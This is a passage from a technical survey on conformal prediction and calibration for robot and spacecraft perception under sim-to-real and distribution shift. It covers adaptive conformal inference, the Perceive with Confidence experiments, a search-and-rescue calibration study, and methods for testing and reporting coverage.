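A few labelled real images do not give a useful limit on the shift either. For threshold sets, it is enough to bound the largest amount by which the cumulative share of real scores falls below that of simulated scores. With n independent real scores, a standard inequality limits the sampling error in this gap to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 30 and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.22, so the upper limit on the shift would exceed α = 0.1 even if the simulator were perfect. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 600 images. Calibrating directly on real images can guarantee 90% coverage with the same confidence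 from only 29 images.

Unlabelled images are even less useful for limiting the size of the shift. Under covariate shift, they can at best be used to estimate the distance between the simulated and real distributions of whole images. On SPEED+ that distance is at least 0.68, which is too large to be a useful limit. If the relation between image and label has also changed, unlabelled images provide no upper limit.

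An engineer might take ε from an earlier mission with a similar camera and renderer, but this assumes that the new shift is no larger than the old one. It may be more useful to calculate the largest shift for which a given threshold still guarantees the required coverage. For example, a threshold set at α = 0.01 in simulation keeps average coverage at 90% or more as long as the total variation distance is at most 0.09. Reviewers can then judge whether the shift is plausibly that small.

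### Shift caused by the robot's own movement

The methods described so far treat the shift as coming from the robot's environment. Calibration also causes a shift, because larger boxes around obstacles change the robot's path and therefore the angles from which it sees them.

Dixit and colleagues show that a robot's path can easily affect how often its perception fails. They calibrated a detector on its average performance over sampled positions, then changed only the planner, giving ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The share of simulated rooms in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space rose from 54% to 64%, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%. Perception would therefore have seemed to improve if judged by collisions alone.

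Widening the prediction sets to allow for a shift of this size is impractical here. Under the original planner, the KL divergence between the positions the robot visited and those used for calibration was 2.09. With that value as the limit and α = 0.15, the robust method would need almost 20 million simulated examples to give a finite threshold, assuming the team computed the divergence with natural logarithms. The wider boxes would also change the robot's path again, which would change the divergence.

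### Calibrating on whole rooms

Dixit and colleagues' Perceive with Confidence does not need to predict the robot's path, because it gives each room a single score based on the enlargement needed across all sampled positions. If a new room's score is below the threshold, the enlarged boxes enclose every visible obstacle at whichever of those positions the robot visits, in any order.

The team built 400 simulated rooms, each 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs, and sampled 2,000 combinations of position and velocity. They chose α = 0.15 and required the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms, which lowers the miscoverage level used for calibration to about 0.11. The resulting threshold moves each side of a box outwards by 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres when the calibration averages over positions.

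Boxes this large would block much of a room, but the robot can safely shrink the blocked area as it moves. At each step, it keeps space marked as occupied only if both the old map and the new boxes mark it that way. In a room where the guarantee holds, every set of boxes encloses the visible obstacles, so their overlap does too. Coverage of 85% for each image separately would not justify this update, because a single miss could erase part of a chair from the map. The planner then keeps the robot inside known free space and rejects any movement that would make a later collision unavoidable.

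In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions when using Perceive With Confidence. The extended version of *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot reached its goal less often, in 90% of rooms compared with 97% under a simple rule that enlarges boxes more when the detector is less confident. Under that rule, however, the robot collided in 3% of rooms and missed part of an obstacle in 67%, compared with 7% under Perceive With Confidence. Using half of the 400 rooms to fine-tune the detector and the other half for calibration reduced the enlargement to 0.64 metres and raised the share of goals reached to 94%.

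The shape of the prediction also matters. When the chairs stood at arbitrary angles, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them badly, and the enlargement grew to 1.10 metres. Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with a network that predicts the distance from each point in the room to the nearest surface, and calibrated the distance below which a point counts as occupied. The robot then reached its goal far more often, still without collisions.

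The hardware tests used the threshold from simulation on a four-legged robot with a depth camera. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, above the 85% target. With the averaged calibration, it missed part of an obstacle in every trial and collided in half of them. When Mei and colleagues later raised the average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second in 15 further arrangements, the robot collided in 20% of trials, compared with 66.7% with the averaged calibration.

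The 20% collision rate exceeds the permitted 15%, but it reflects three collisions in 15 trials. A system with a true rate of 15% would have at least that many about 40% of the time. The slower tests, with three failures in 30, are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 24%.

The guarantee covers the shift caused by the robot's path but not the shift from simulation to reality, because it assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. It also assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot knows its own position and speed, and that the sampled positions represent all those it will visit. The team chose depth measurements as input because they differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do, and built the rooms from models of real furniture. But the slower hardware tests had four to eight chairs per room, more than most of the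 calibration rooms, and none of those chairs had appeared in calibration. The good results in those tests are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover them.

Calibrating on a small number of real rooms would close this gap. Using the largest score from 29 independent rooms as the threshold gives at least 85% coverage with 99% confidence, and the team had already recorded the true chair positions in 30 rooms. Computing the scores takes more work, because each one requires the detector's output from every sampled position in the room. A simulator can render those views automatically, but a real robot would have to carry its camera to each position.

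## Adjusting prediction sets during operation

A threshold fixed before deployment, with or without a safety margin, stays the same however often the prediction sets miss. If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the system can correct the threshold as it runs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a simple way to do this, known as ACI. ACI enlarges the sets after each miss and shrinks them slightly after each success, and it needs no assumption about how the data change.

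### The update rule

ACI keeps a working level αₜ, which usually starts at the target α. For case t, it takes the threshold that the calibration scores give at miscoverage level αₜ. When the true answer arrives, it records an error eₜ, which is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so the level holds steady when one case in ten is a miss.

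The table shows five steps for the earlier example, in which simulated errors are exponential with mean 1 metre and real errors have mean 2 metres. The threshold at level αₜ is −ln αₜ.

| Step | Working level | Threshold | Actual error | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 2.30 m | 1.4 m | covered | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 2.29 m | 3.1 m | missed | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 2.39 m | 2.6 m | missed | 0.083 |
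| 4 | 0.083 | 2.49 m | 0.7 m | covered | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 2.48 m | 2.5 m | missed | 0.075 |

The next threshold is 2.59 metres. Covering 90% of real errors requires a threshold of 4.61 metres, which corresponds to a working level of 0.01. If the update at every step equalled its average, coverage would rise from 68% to 88% in about 90 steps.

Near that level, a step size of 0.01 is too coarse. Two misses in a row would take the level from 0.010 to −0.008, and the next nine sets would contain every possible distance. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* that ACI is prone to infinite sets after a run of misses, and they prefer quantile tracking, which moves the threshold itself by η(eₜ − α). With η = 0.1 metres, a miss raises the threshold by 9 cm and a success lowers it by 1 cm, so the sets stay finite.

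ACI also works poorly if real scores often exceed every simulated one. If 40% of real scores are larger than the largest simulated score, no finite threshold taken from the simulated scores can cover more than 60% of cases. ACI can then reach 90% coverage only by returning every label at least three quarters of the time. Replacing the simulated scores with real ones as they arrive avoids this problem.

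### What the long-run bound says

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T

The working level cannot drift far. Below 0, the set contains every label, so it cannot miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives Gibbs and Candès's bound:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

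With γ = 0.01, a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, this limit is 0.91/100, or about 0.9 percentage points. The limit on excess misses is tighter, because the level can fall by at most 0.11 from its starting point. Coverage over the 10,000 steps is therefore at least 89.9%, whatever the data.

This is an average over the whole run, and coverage at any one moment can be much lower. Suppose a car passes through 400 easy frames, in which every error is smaller than the median simulated error, so all the sets cover the truth and the working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.5. The car then enters a tunnel where the model's errors exceed any finite threshold, and the sets miss 56 times in a row before the level drops below zero. The sets miss in only 12.3% of the 456 frames, but all the misses are in the tunnel, where the sets were smallest because the previous frames had been easy.

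Prediction sets can also miss the true answer in hard scenes indefinitely if those scenes are rare enough. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives algorithms for long-run coverage within groups of cases. As with separate thresholds for day and night, each group needs its own true answers.

The bound does not ensure useful sets either. A method that ignores the data can repeat a cycle of returning the full set of labels for nine cases and an empty set for the tenth. After 10,000 cases, its coverage is exactly 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline, and *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses a random version, which returns an empty set with probability α and the full set otherwise.

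*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) excludes such methods by also requiring low regret. Regret is a method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. The loss is the same one Chen and Li's method uses, and it penalises thresholds that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. If scores can range from 0 to D and every score equals D/2, a fixed threshold of D/2 has no loss, whereas the alternating method loses 0.09D per case on average, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of cases. Low regret alone is not enough, however, because a method whose threshold depends on the input can have low regret without any meaningful coverage.

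### Choosing the step size

The long-run bound doesn't help in choosing γ, because it always shrinks as γ increases. With γ = 1.2, the bound after 10,000 steps is under 0.02 percentage points. But a single miss at level 0.1 would lower the level to −0.98, and the next nine sets would contain every label, much as in the alternating method.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 when predicting stock volatility and election-night county vote totals. They show that, in a simplified model of drifting data, the best γ is about √(2v), where v is the average change per step in the ideal working level. If that level moves by 0.00005 per step, the best γ is about 0.01. An engineer rarely knows v, and a γ that suits a sudden change of lighting is too large once conditions settle. El Halabi and Brandt (*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, 2026) found that, in simulations with unchanging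 data, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened a combined measure of interval width and misses by 7% without improving coverage.

Later variants reduce the need to choose a step size. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also by Gibbs and Candès, combines several step sizes and favours those that have worked well recently. Strongly adaptive methods aim for low regret in every interval of a given length, so that good performance early on cannot offset poor performance later. The universal-portfolio method removes the step size by treating the problem as dividing money among investments.

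*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) also describes conformal PID control, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of an industrial controller. Quantile tracking is the proportional part because it reacts to the latest error. Integral control adds a correction based on the running total of eₜ − α, so a small but persistent excess of misses eventually produces a large correction. Another component forecasts the next scores and can widen the sets before an expected difficulty.

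Their own method also chooses among sets of different sizes based on the expected loss from the action each would lead to, while a separate correction keeps long-run coverage at the target level. On four time series problems, its decisions led to lower average losses than those of the methods they compared it with.

### Where the true answer comes from

All these methods require knowing whether past prediction sets contained the true value, which is often impossible for a perception model. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where it is possible. A legged robot can measure the shape of the ground by walking over it, and a robot that forecasts another agent's path can observe where the agent goes. The table compares these cases with other settings.

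| Prediction | Source of the true answer | Wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle's future position | Watching where it goes | Length of the forecast | The vehicle may leave view |
| Shape of the terrain ahead | Walking over it | Seconds | No answers for terrain the robot avoids |
| Class of a distant object | A later close-range view | Seconds to minutes | No answers for objects it never approaches |
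| Distance from a camera image | A second sensor, such as lidar | Almost none | The second sensor's errors count as truth |
| Pose of a satellite in orbit | Usually none | Not applicable | No feedback to correct the sets |

Dolgov rules out adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for spacecraft because no labels are available in orbit to provide the feedback it needs. A later estimate from closer range could provide that feedback only if it were reliable, and Dolgov's position spheres often failed to contain the true position even at close range.

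### Delayed and missing answers

Gibbs and Candès left delayed feedback as an open problem. El Halabi and Brandt analyse a version of ACI in which feedback arrives d steps late. With a delay of five steps, the result of step 1 sets the level for step 6, which sets the level for step 11. The method is therefore five separate copies of ACI, each using a fifth of the data, and the long-run bound becomes about d times as large. With the same settings as before, a delay of ten steps raises the bound from 0.9 to 9.1 percentage points.

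Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, instead analyse a single threshold that changes whenever any answer arrives. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, the bound for the same delay is only 1.1 points. Sharing one threshold is therefore much safer over a run of limited length.

Coverage can be good on average over a long run but poor after a sudden change. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, longer delays generally deepened the drop in coverage but did not always slow recovery. After the average error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, perhaps because they used a larger step size for the longest delays. Measuring coverage over a moving window of 100 steps lengthened both recovery times.

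Another proposal is to compare the feedback delay with the time over which errors stay correlated. If the correlation fades over about 20 frames, feedback that arrives after 40 frames provides little information about the current frame. The ratio of the delay to the correlation time explained performance well when each error resembled the previous one, but much less well when the data switched abruptly between two regimes.

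Sometimes the answer never arrives. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues handle this by dividing each update by the probability p of seeing the answer:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + (η/p)(eₜ − α) if the answer arrives, and τₜ₊₁ = τₜ otherwise

Weighting each answer by 1/p, where p is the probability that it arrives, corrects for missing answers. If one in ten arrives, each counts ten times as much. This keeps long-run coverage on target only on average over which answers arrive, because the threshold does not change during a long gap between them. The correction also requires p to be known and above zero, so it cannot help with terrain that a robot always avoids. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) shows how to include prior knowledge about the threshold without losing long-run coverage.

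Zhao, Simmons and colleagues tested their method on a real seven-jointed arm that had learned to wipe away a drawn line by imitating a person. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the arm's prediction sets grew, and it asked for help more often than it did with an earlier method based on disagreement between networks. The team cautions that the guarantee concerns the long run, while robot deployments are finite.

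A robot may also be unable to track every object long enough to check its prediction. Wang and Simeone study a system that can track only K pending predictions at once. It randomly chooses which to track and for how long, and gives more weight to the answers it receives to compensate for those it misses. For 10,000 cases and delays of up to 100 steps, the coverage gap is proportional to 0.1 with one tracking slot, 0.025 with four and 0.01 with no limit, so four slots achieve most of the reduction that unlimited tracking would.

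*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the system never learns whether its predictions were right. At each step, the system either outputs a set or asks for the label, and it uses the labels to estimate how well each of several candidate thresholds would have worked. A spacecraft might do something similar by sending a few images to Earth, if people there could determine the pose accurately.

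This approach gives only a weak guarantee over short runs. With six candidate thresholds, 10,000 cases and a target of 90%, the method requests about 460 labels and guarantees an expected coverage of only 73%, counting each label request as a miss. With a million cases, it requests 10,000 labels and guarantees 86%. Actual coverage was higher than the guarantee in tests on shifted images of digits and objects. The method needs far more labels than calibrating directly on exchangeable real images because it allows for arbitrary changes.

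### Wrong answers

Errors in the feedback have a lasting effect, because ACI matches the rate of apparent misses to α. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case in which a fixed share of the true labels is replaced by random ones. If α is 10%, that share is 5%, there are 1,000 classes and the sets are small, nearly every random label looks like a miss. These apparent misses use up half of the permitted 10%, so the sets grow until they cover about 94.7% of the true labels.

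On ImageNet with 15% random labels, coverage was 8.4 points from its 90% target and the prediction sets averaged 171 labels. Xi and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the expected effect of the random labels from each update, cut the gap to 0.2 points and the average set size to 13 labels.

The correction requires a known noise rate and errors spread evenly over the classes. A second sensor's errors are unlikely to be so regular. If a lidar consistently reports glass walls as open space, ACI will adjust the sets to contain that wrong answer, and coverage measured against the lidar will look correct.

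### Changing behaviour as the threshold grows

A rising threshold is also a warning that the model has become less reliable, and a robot can respond by acting more cautiously. Huang and colleagues call this conformal policy learning. In their simplest version, a network predicts a measure of danger lₜ, and quantile tracking maintains a threshold qₜ for the error in that prediction. The robot follows a cautious policy whenever

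lₜ + qₜ ≥ q_safe

and a faster one otherwise, where q_safe is a limit chosen by the engineer. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning that received lₜ and qₜ as inputs and had to work out for themselves how to respond.

One test used a simulated four-lane motorway with 50 other cars. The danger measure was how close the nearest car was predicted to be three steps later. The team trained the predictor and policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then raised the top speed to create a shift. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The table shows the average run length, with average speed in metres per second in brackets.

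| Policy | Speeds 20–30 | Speeds 20–40 | Speeds 20–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 33.6 s (29.0) | 19.4 s (35.1) | 13.3 s (36.0) |
| Learned, without qₜ | 32.7 s (29.3) | 19.4 s (34.5) | 20.3 s (34.1) |
| Learned, with qₜ | 32.2 s (29.4) | 25.0 s (32.1) | 20.1 s (34.0) |
| Switching | 38.7 s (24.2) | 37.8 s (23.9) | 34.9 s (25.3) |

Switching was by far the safest method, partly because the car drove more slowly. But when the team varied q_safe, the car also drove faster with switching than with the alternatives at the same level of safety. The learned policies gained little from qₜ. Huang and colleagues suggest that these policies saw only small values of qₜ in training and so didn't learn how to respond to large ones. The policies received the positions and speeds of nearby cars instead of camera images, so this experiment did not test perception.

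The other test used a real four-legged robot that followed a path using a tracking camera. A network predicted whether the camera's software would soon lose track of the robot's position, and the robot slowed down when lₜ + qₜ reached 0.8. The software reports its own tracking failures, so the true outcome was known within a fraction of a second. The team deliberately created the shift by training the network with one setting of the robot's speed controller and then allowing a much wider range.

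With qₜ, the robot generally ended closer to its starting point on closed paths than with lₜ alone, but usually took slightly longer. The team ran each of three paths only three times per condition. The result shows that the method can respond to a change in how a robot moves, but the network had learned from real data, so the experiment did not directly test transfer from simulation to reality.

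The guarantee for these policies depends on an assumption that Huang and colleagues call "eventually safe", which requires the robot's behaviour to bring the error rate below α if the threshold stays high for long enough. Slowing down often does this, because it makes perception easier. For a spacecraft, the obvious cautious response is to back away from the target. This would lower the risk of collision, but it would also make perception harder, because the position estimates of Dolgov's networks became less reliable with distance.

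## Testing and reporting before deployment

Any repair needs a test on real data before the model is deployed. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually broad test of this kind on two models for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots. They measured ECE, tried three corrections to the confidence scores and compared four conformal methods, using simulated and real images of the same disaster-training arena. One model had an excellent ECE on the real images but left about 99% of their pixels unlabelled.

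### Two models in one arena

The dataset contains 505 images rendered in the simulator Isaac Sim and 735 photographs of a physical version of the same arena. The team tested on 52 renderings and 72 photographs. They used another 104 renderings to fit the confidence corrections and conformal thresholds.

The first model is a terrain classifier built as a Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN), a brain-inspired design. Its units compete in groups, and one unit in each group usually gets nearly all of the probability. The team cut each image into 220 square patches, which the classifier assigns to ground, grass, gravel, wood or background. They scored only the patches in which one of the four terrains fills at least 80% of the area, which make up about 70% of all patches.

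The second model, the segmenter YOLOv8m-seg, outlines regions of an image, gives each region one of nine labels and leaves the rest unlabelled. Its developers trained it on a separate search-and-rescue dataset. A pixel counts towards the model's accuracy and ECE only if the model labels it and its true class is grass, gravel or wood. Emission coverage is the share of the input that a model labels, and it is unrelated to conformal coverage.

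| Model | Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Emission coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | Simulated | 60.4% | 0.385 | every patch |
| Terrain classifier | Real | 58.1% | 0.403 | every patch |
| Segmenter | Simulated | 54.0% | 0.448 | 6.0% of pixels |
| Segmenter | Real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 1.0% of pixels |

The classifier is right about 60% of the time and is badly overconfident on both sets. Its accuracy is consistently below its confidence, so the ECE equals average confidence minus average accuracy. Average confidence must therefore be about 99% on the renderings and 98% on the photographs.

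It is unclear whether the move to real images made calibration worse. Patches from one image share lighting and terrain, and when the team grouped patches by image, the 95% interval for the change in ECE ran from −0.022 to +0.059, so the data are compatible with no change. Treating every patch as independent ignores these shared conditions and gives a narrower interval, from +0.005 to +0.032, which excludes zero.

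The segmenter's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035 on the photographs, which Argüello Ron and colleagues call an artefact because the segmenter labelled only a sixth as many pixels there, and those were easy. They scored even fewer pixels than the emission coverage suggests, 217,528 of about 66 million real pixels (0.3%), because most of the labelled pixels did not belong to the three terrain classes.

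In the study's pixel counts, about nine tenths of the drop in labelled pixels from simulation to real images is in one search-and-rescue class, S100, which covered 5.2% of the simulated pixels and 0.5% of the real ones. Labelling grass, gravel or wood as S100 counts as a mistake, and at least 60% of the scored mistakes in simulation must have been of this kind. The segmenter's accuracy on real images is therefore high partly because it output S100 much less often.

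Lowering the confidence threshold would hardly help, because the segmenter already keeps any region with a confidence above 0.001. Some pixels should stay unlabeled, because the segmenter has no class for bare ground. A fairer measure would be the share of pixels labeled among those whose true class the segmenter can predict.

The labelled pixels are also unevenly spread. The segmenter labelled 44.1% of the pixels in one photograph. If that photograph is among the 72 test images, it contains more than half of all the labelled real pixels.

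Object detectors have the same problem, since D-ECE ignores the objects they miss. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, point out that such measures reward discarding nearly all predictions. A detector that keeps only its five most confident boxes in a scene with 100 objects can have a near-perfect ECE. Average precision instead rewards keeping every prediction, including hundreds of redundant ones. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan propose an object-level calibration error, which groups predictions by true object so that missed objects count against the model.

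Measuring emission coverage requires no labels, so an operator could notice a drop from 6% to 1% early in a mission. Argüello Ron and colleagues suggest rejecting the output and using a fallback when such a drop occurs.

### Corrections fitted in simulation

The team fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on simulated data, then applied them unchanged to the photographs.

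| Model | Correction | ECE, simulated | ECE, real | Accuracy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 58.1% |
| Terrain classifier | Temperature | 0.055 | 0.067 | 58.1% |
| Terrain classifier | Platt | 0.046 | 0.073 | 65.0% |
| Terrain classifier | Isotonic | 0.044 | 0.071 | 66.7% |
| Segmenter | None | 0.448 | 0.035 | 98.5% |
| Segmenter | Temperature | 0.201 | 0.642 | 98.5% |
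| Segmenter | Platt | 0.301 | 0.245 | 98.5% |
| Segmenter | Isotonic | 0.301 | 0.248 | 98.5% |

All three corrections work for the classifier because it is overconfident by about 40 percentage points in both settings. The corrections' ECEs on real patches are too close to rank. Isotonic regression is still the best choice because it also re-ranks the classes, which raises accuracy by 8.6 points.

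The segmenter's fitted temperature is 18.96, which suits simulated pixels that are labeled incorrectly almost half the time. On the photographs, this temperature lowers average confidence to about 34% on pixels where 98.5% of the labels are correct. A robot that ignores labels with less than 50% confidence would discard most of the few correct labels it has. An engineer who tested only in simulation would have seen the ECE fall by more than half and approved the correction.

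Argüello Ron and colleagues conclude that the right correction depends on the model's architecture. Their evidence also fits the idea that a correction transfers if the confidence errors are similar in both settings, which was the explanation suggested for the conflicting results on VisDA and street scenes. Because the study used only one model of each type, it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the data.

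### Prediction sets for the terrain classifier

The team applied the conformal methods only to the classifier, using the adaptive score, which sums the probabilities from the most probable class down to the true one. This score fails when a model is almost always certain. If the most probable class has a probability of 0.99999999, the sum is practically 1 whether the true class ranks first or last.

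About 87% of the 16,673 calibration scores lie within one ten-millionth of 1. The threshold is therefore practically 1 for any miscoverage level below about 0.87. A running total never exceeds 1, so every prediction set contains all five classes. Weighting the simulated scores doesn't help, because even the most extreme weights in the study would leave more than a third of the total weight at 1. The simulated and real images also had the usual lack of overlap, which makes weighting difficult. A classifier that used only the average and spread of each image's colours distinguished renderings from photographs almost perfectly.

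The table shows coverage on real patches, with average set size in brackets. The last row, which is not from the study, shows the result of ignoring the image and always answering with the four terrain classes.

| Method | Nominal 95% | Nominal 90% | Nominal 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) |
| Weighted conformal | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) |
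| Tempered scores | 100% (5.0) | 93.0% (4.0) | 79.4% (2.5) |
| Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) | 95.7% (4.2) | 90.7% (3.5) | 80.6% (2.5) |
| Always the four terrain classes | 100% (4.0) | 100% (4.0) | 100% (4.0) |

Tempering divides the log-probabilities by a temperature before computing the score. The temperature here is 12.01, which gave the smallest sets on the simulated calibration data. Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of almost 1, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁴. After tempering they become 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, so the score can again distinguish the second class from the third. About 8% of the scores are still 1, which is enough to make the sets useless at 95% nominal coverage.

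With a 90% target, tempered scores gave only 86.2% coverage on new simulated patches, even though the threshold was also set on simulated patches. The team calculates that this is about 11 standard errors below the target. If grouping by image widens the error about threefold, as it did for the ECE, and the calibration images add their own error, the shortfall is closer to three standard errors. Even that shortfall is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the calibration and test renderings are not fully exchangeable.

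ACI's results look the best, but they are evidence that the code works and hardly any evidence about the classifier or the shift. ACI comes within 0.7 points of every target, and never by including every class in every set. However, the team gave it the true label of each real patch after each prediction, so it meets its target largely by construction, as the long-run bound of Gibbs and Candès shows. For the 10,413 scored patches and a step size of 0.01, that bound limits the gap between coverage and a nominal 90% target to about 0.9 points, whatever the data.

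The set-size result is more informative, but modest. The classifier can output "background", but no scored patch has that true label. A fixed set of ground, grass, gravel and wood therefore always contains the true label, and it is smaller than ACI's average set at nominal 95% coverage. At nominal 80% coverage, tempered scores gave sets of the same average size as ACI's without using any real labels.

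If the team used the standard ACI update, the equation behind the long-run bound implies that the working level rose from 0.10 to about 0.83 in the run with 90.7% coverage. The study's other runs, with three values of α and two step sizes, all imply a final level of about 0.8. At that level, the threshold is roughly the 20th percentile of the simulated scores, which is still within one ten-millionth of 1. ACI's sets would then depend on differences in the seventh decimal place or beyond, where computer rounding matters.

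Rounding pushed some running totals slightly above 1, so the code excluded the last class from sets that should have contained it. Fixing this changed the coverage of split and weighted conformal prediction by 2 to 9 points. A second bug made ACI's working level drift during its first 1,000 steps, before it was meant to start adapting. The team added automatic tests for both errors. Anyone can run a similar check by setting the threshold to its maximum and confirming that every set contains every label.

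Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend fitting tempered scores offline and updating them in the field with adaptive conformal inference (ACI). The updates would require true terrain labels from the disaster site, including for ground the robot avoids. If labels are available beforehand, calibrating directly on real images is simpler. The dataset's 144 labelled validation photographs could be used for this, but the study does not test it.

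### Keeping the data apart

An engineer needs separate images for training the model, for fitting its confidence correction and threshold, and for the final test, because a test is only fair if its images were not used to build the system. The split should be by flight, room or site, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the measured errors will be too small.

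Comparing methods also uses up test data. Argüello Ron and colleagues tried three corrections and four conformal methods on the same 72 photographs. A team that picked the best of these would need new photographs to measure how well that method works, since part of its lead may be luck. The same applies to every other choice that affects the output, such as the nonconformity score, the miscoverage level or the confidence below which a detector discards a box, so an engineer should fix them all before the final test.

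A coverage test is useful even when the threshold comes from real images and has a conformal guarantee, because it can reveal coding errors and check whether the calibration images resemble the images in use. To check the resemblance, the test images should come from a later session or a different site, as the first mission's images will. A random split of one day's photographs is exchangeable by design, so it cannot reveal a difference between that day and the next.

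### How precisely a test measures coverage

Suppose a prediction set contains the truth in k of n independent real test cases. The exact 95% interval for coverage runs from L to U, where

P(at least k successes in n trials, if coverage is L) = 0.025

P(at most k successes in n trials, if coverage is U) = 0.025

If 90 of 100 prediction sets contain the true value, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is roughly 82% to 95%. For 900 of 1,000, it is roughly 88% to 92%. The smaller test could not distinguish a system with 84% coverage from one with 94%. The interval applies only to the model and threshold tested. Retraining or recalibrating the model may change its coverage.

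Approval often requires a one-sided confidence bound, such as 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. The table shows how many misses a test of this requirement allows and how likely a system with 95% true coverage is to pass.

| Independent test cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with 95% true coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 300 | 21 | about 95% |
| 1,000 | 84 | almost 100% |

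A system with exactly 90% coverage would pass any of these tests at most 5% of the time. A team that has to demonstrate 90% coverage should therefore set the threshold to target higher coverage, and test on a few hundred independent cases. With only 100 cases, a system with 95% coverage would fail more often than not.

### Grouping correlated frames

These intervals are too narrow if the test cases are correlated. A grouped bootstrap corrects for this by treating each image, flight or room as one unit:

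1. List the groups, each with all of its predictions.
2. Draw the same number of groups at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute coverage over all the predictions in the drawn groups.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same procedure works for ECE. In the search-and-rescue study, grouping made the interval for the change in ECE about 2.9 times as wide. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent cases, so the 19,471 patches gave only as much precision as about 2,300 independent ones.

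Even a weak correlation can have this effect. If each group contains m predictions and any two in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With about 157 scored patches per image, a correlation of only 0.05 within an image explains the widening. Video can reduce the effective sample size much more. If 1,000 frames come from ten flights and the correlation within a flight is 0.2, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 20.8, to about 48 independent frames. A measured coverage of 90% then has an interval of roughly 77% to 97%.

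The groups must be large enough to contain the correlation. Photographs taken a few steps apart in the same arena also resemble each other, so grouping patches by photograph may still leave the interval too narrow. The bootstrap is unreliable with only a handful of groups. It also fails when there are no misses, because every resample then has 100% coverage and the interval has no width. If all the sets in 30 flights contain the truth, the team can instead use an exact calculation with the flight as the unit, and be 95% confident that at least 90.5% of similar flights would have no misses.

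### Breaking coverage down

Average coverage can hide conditions in which the prediction sets nearly always fail, such as the longest distances in Dolgov's sunlamp tests. Testers should therefore report coverage separately by range, class, lighting and any other condition that could affect the sensor.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend reporting the lowest coverage found in any group, a metric they call feature-stratified coverage. When groups are small, this value can be low by chance alone. If a test divides 1,000 cases into 20 groups of 50 and every group has a true coverage of 90%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will have a measured coverage of 82% or less. An engineer should choose the groups before seeing the results, report an interval for each group's coverage, and use new images to retest any group that looks bad.

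Calibration error also varies between classes. In the search-and-rescue study, the ECE for recognising ground rose from 0.253 on simulated patches to 0.324 on real ones, while the ECE for wood fell slightly. The overall ECE rose by only 0.018, so a robot that mostly needs to find solid ground would be affected much more than the average suggests.

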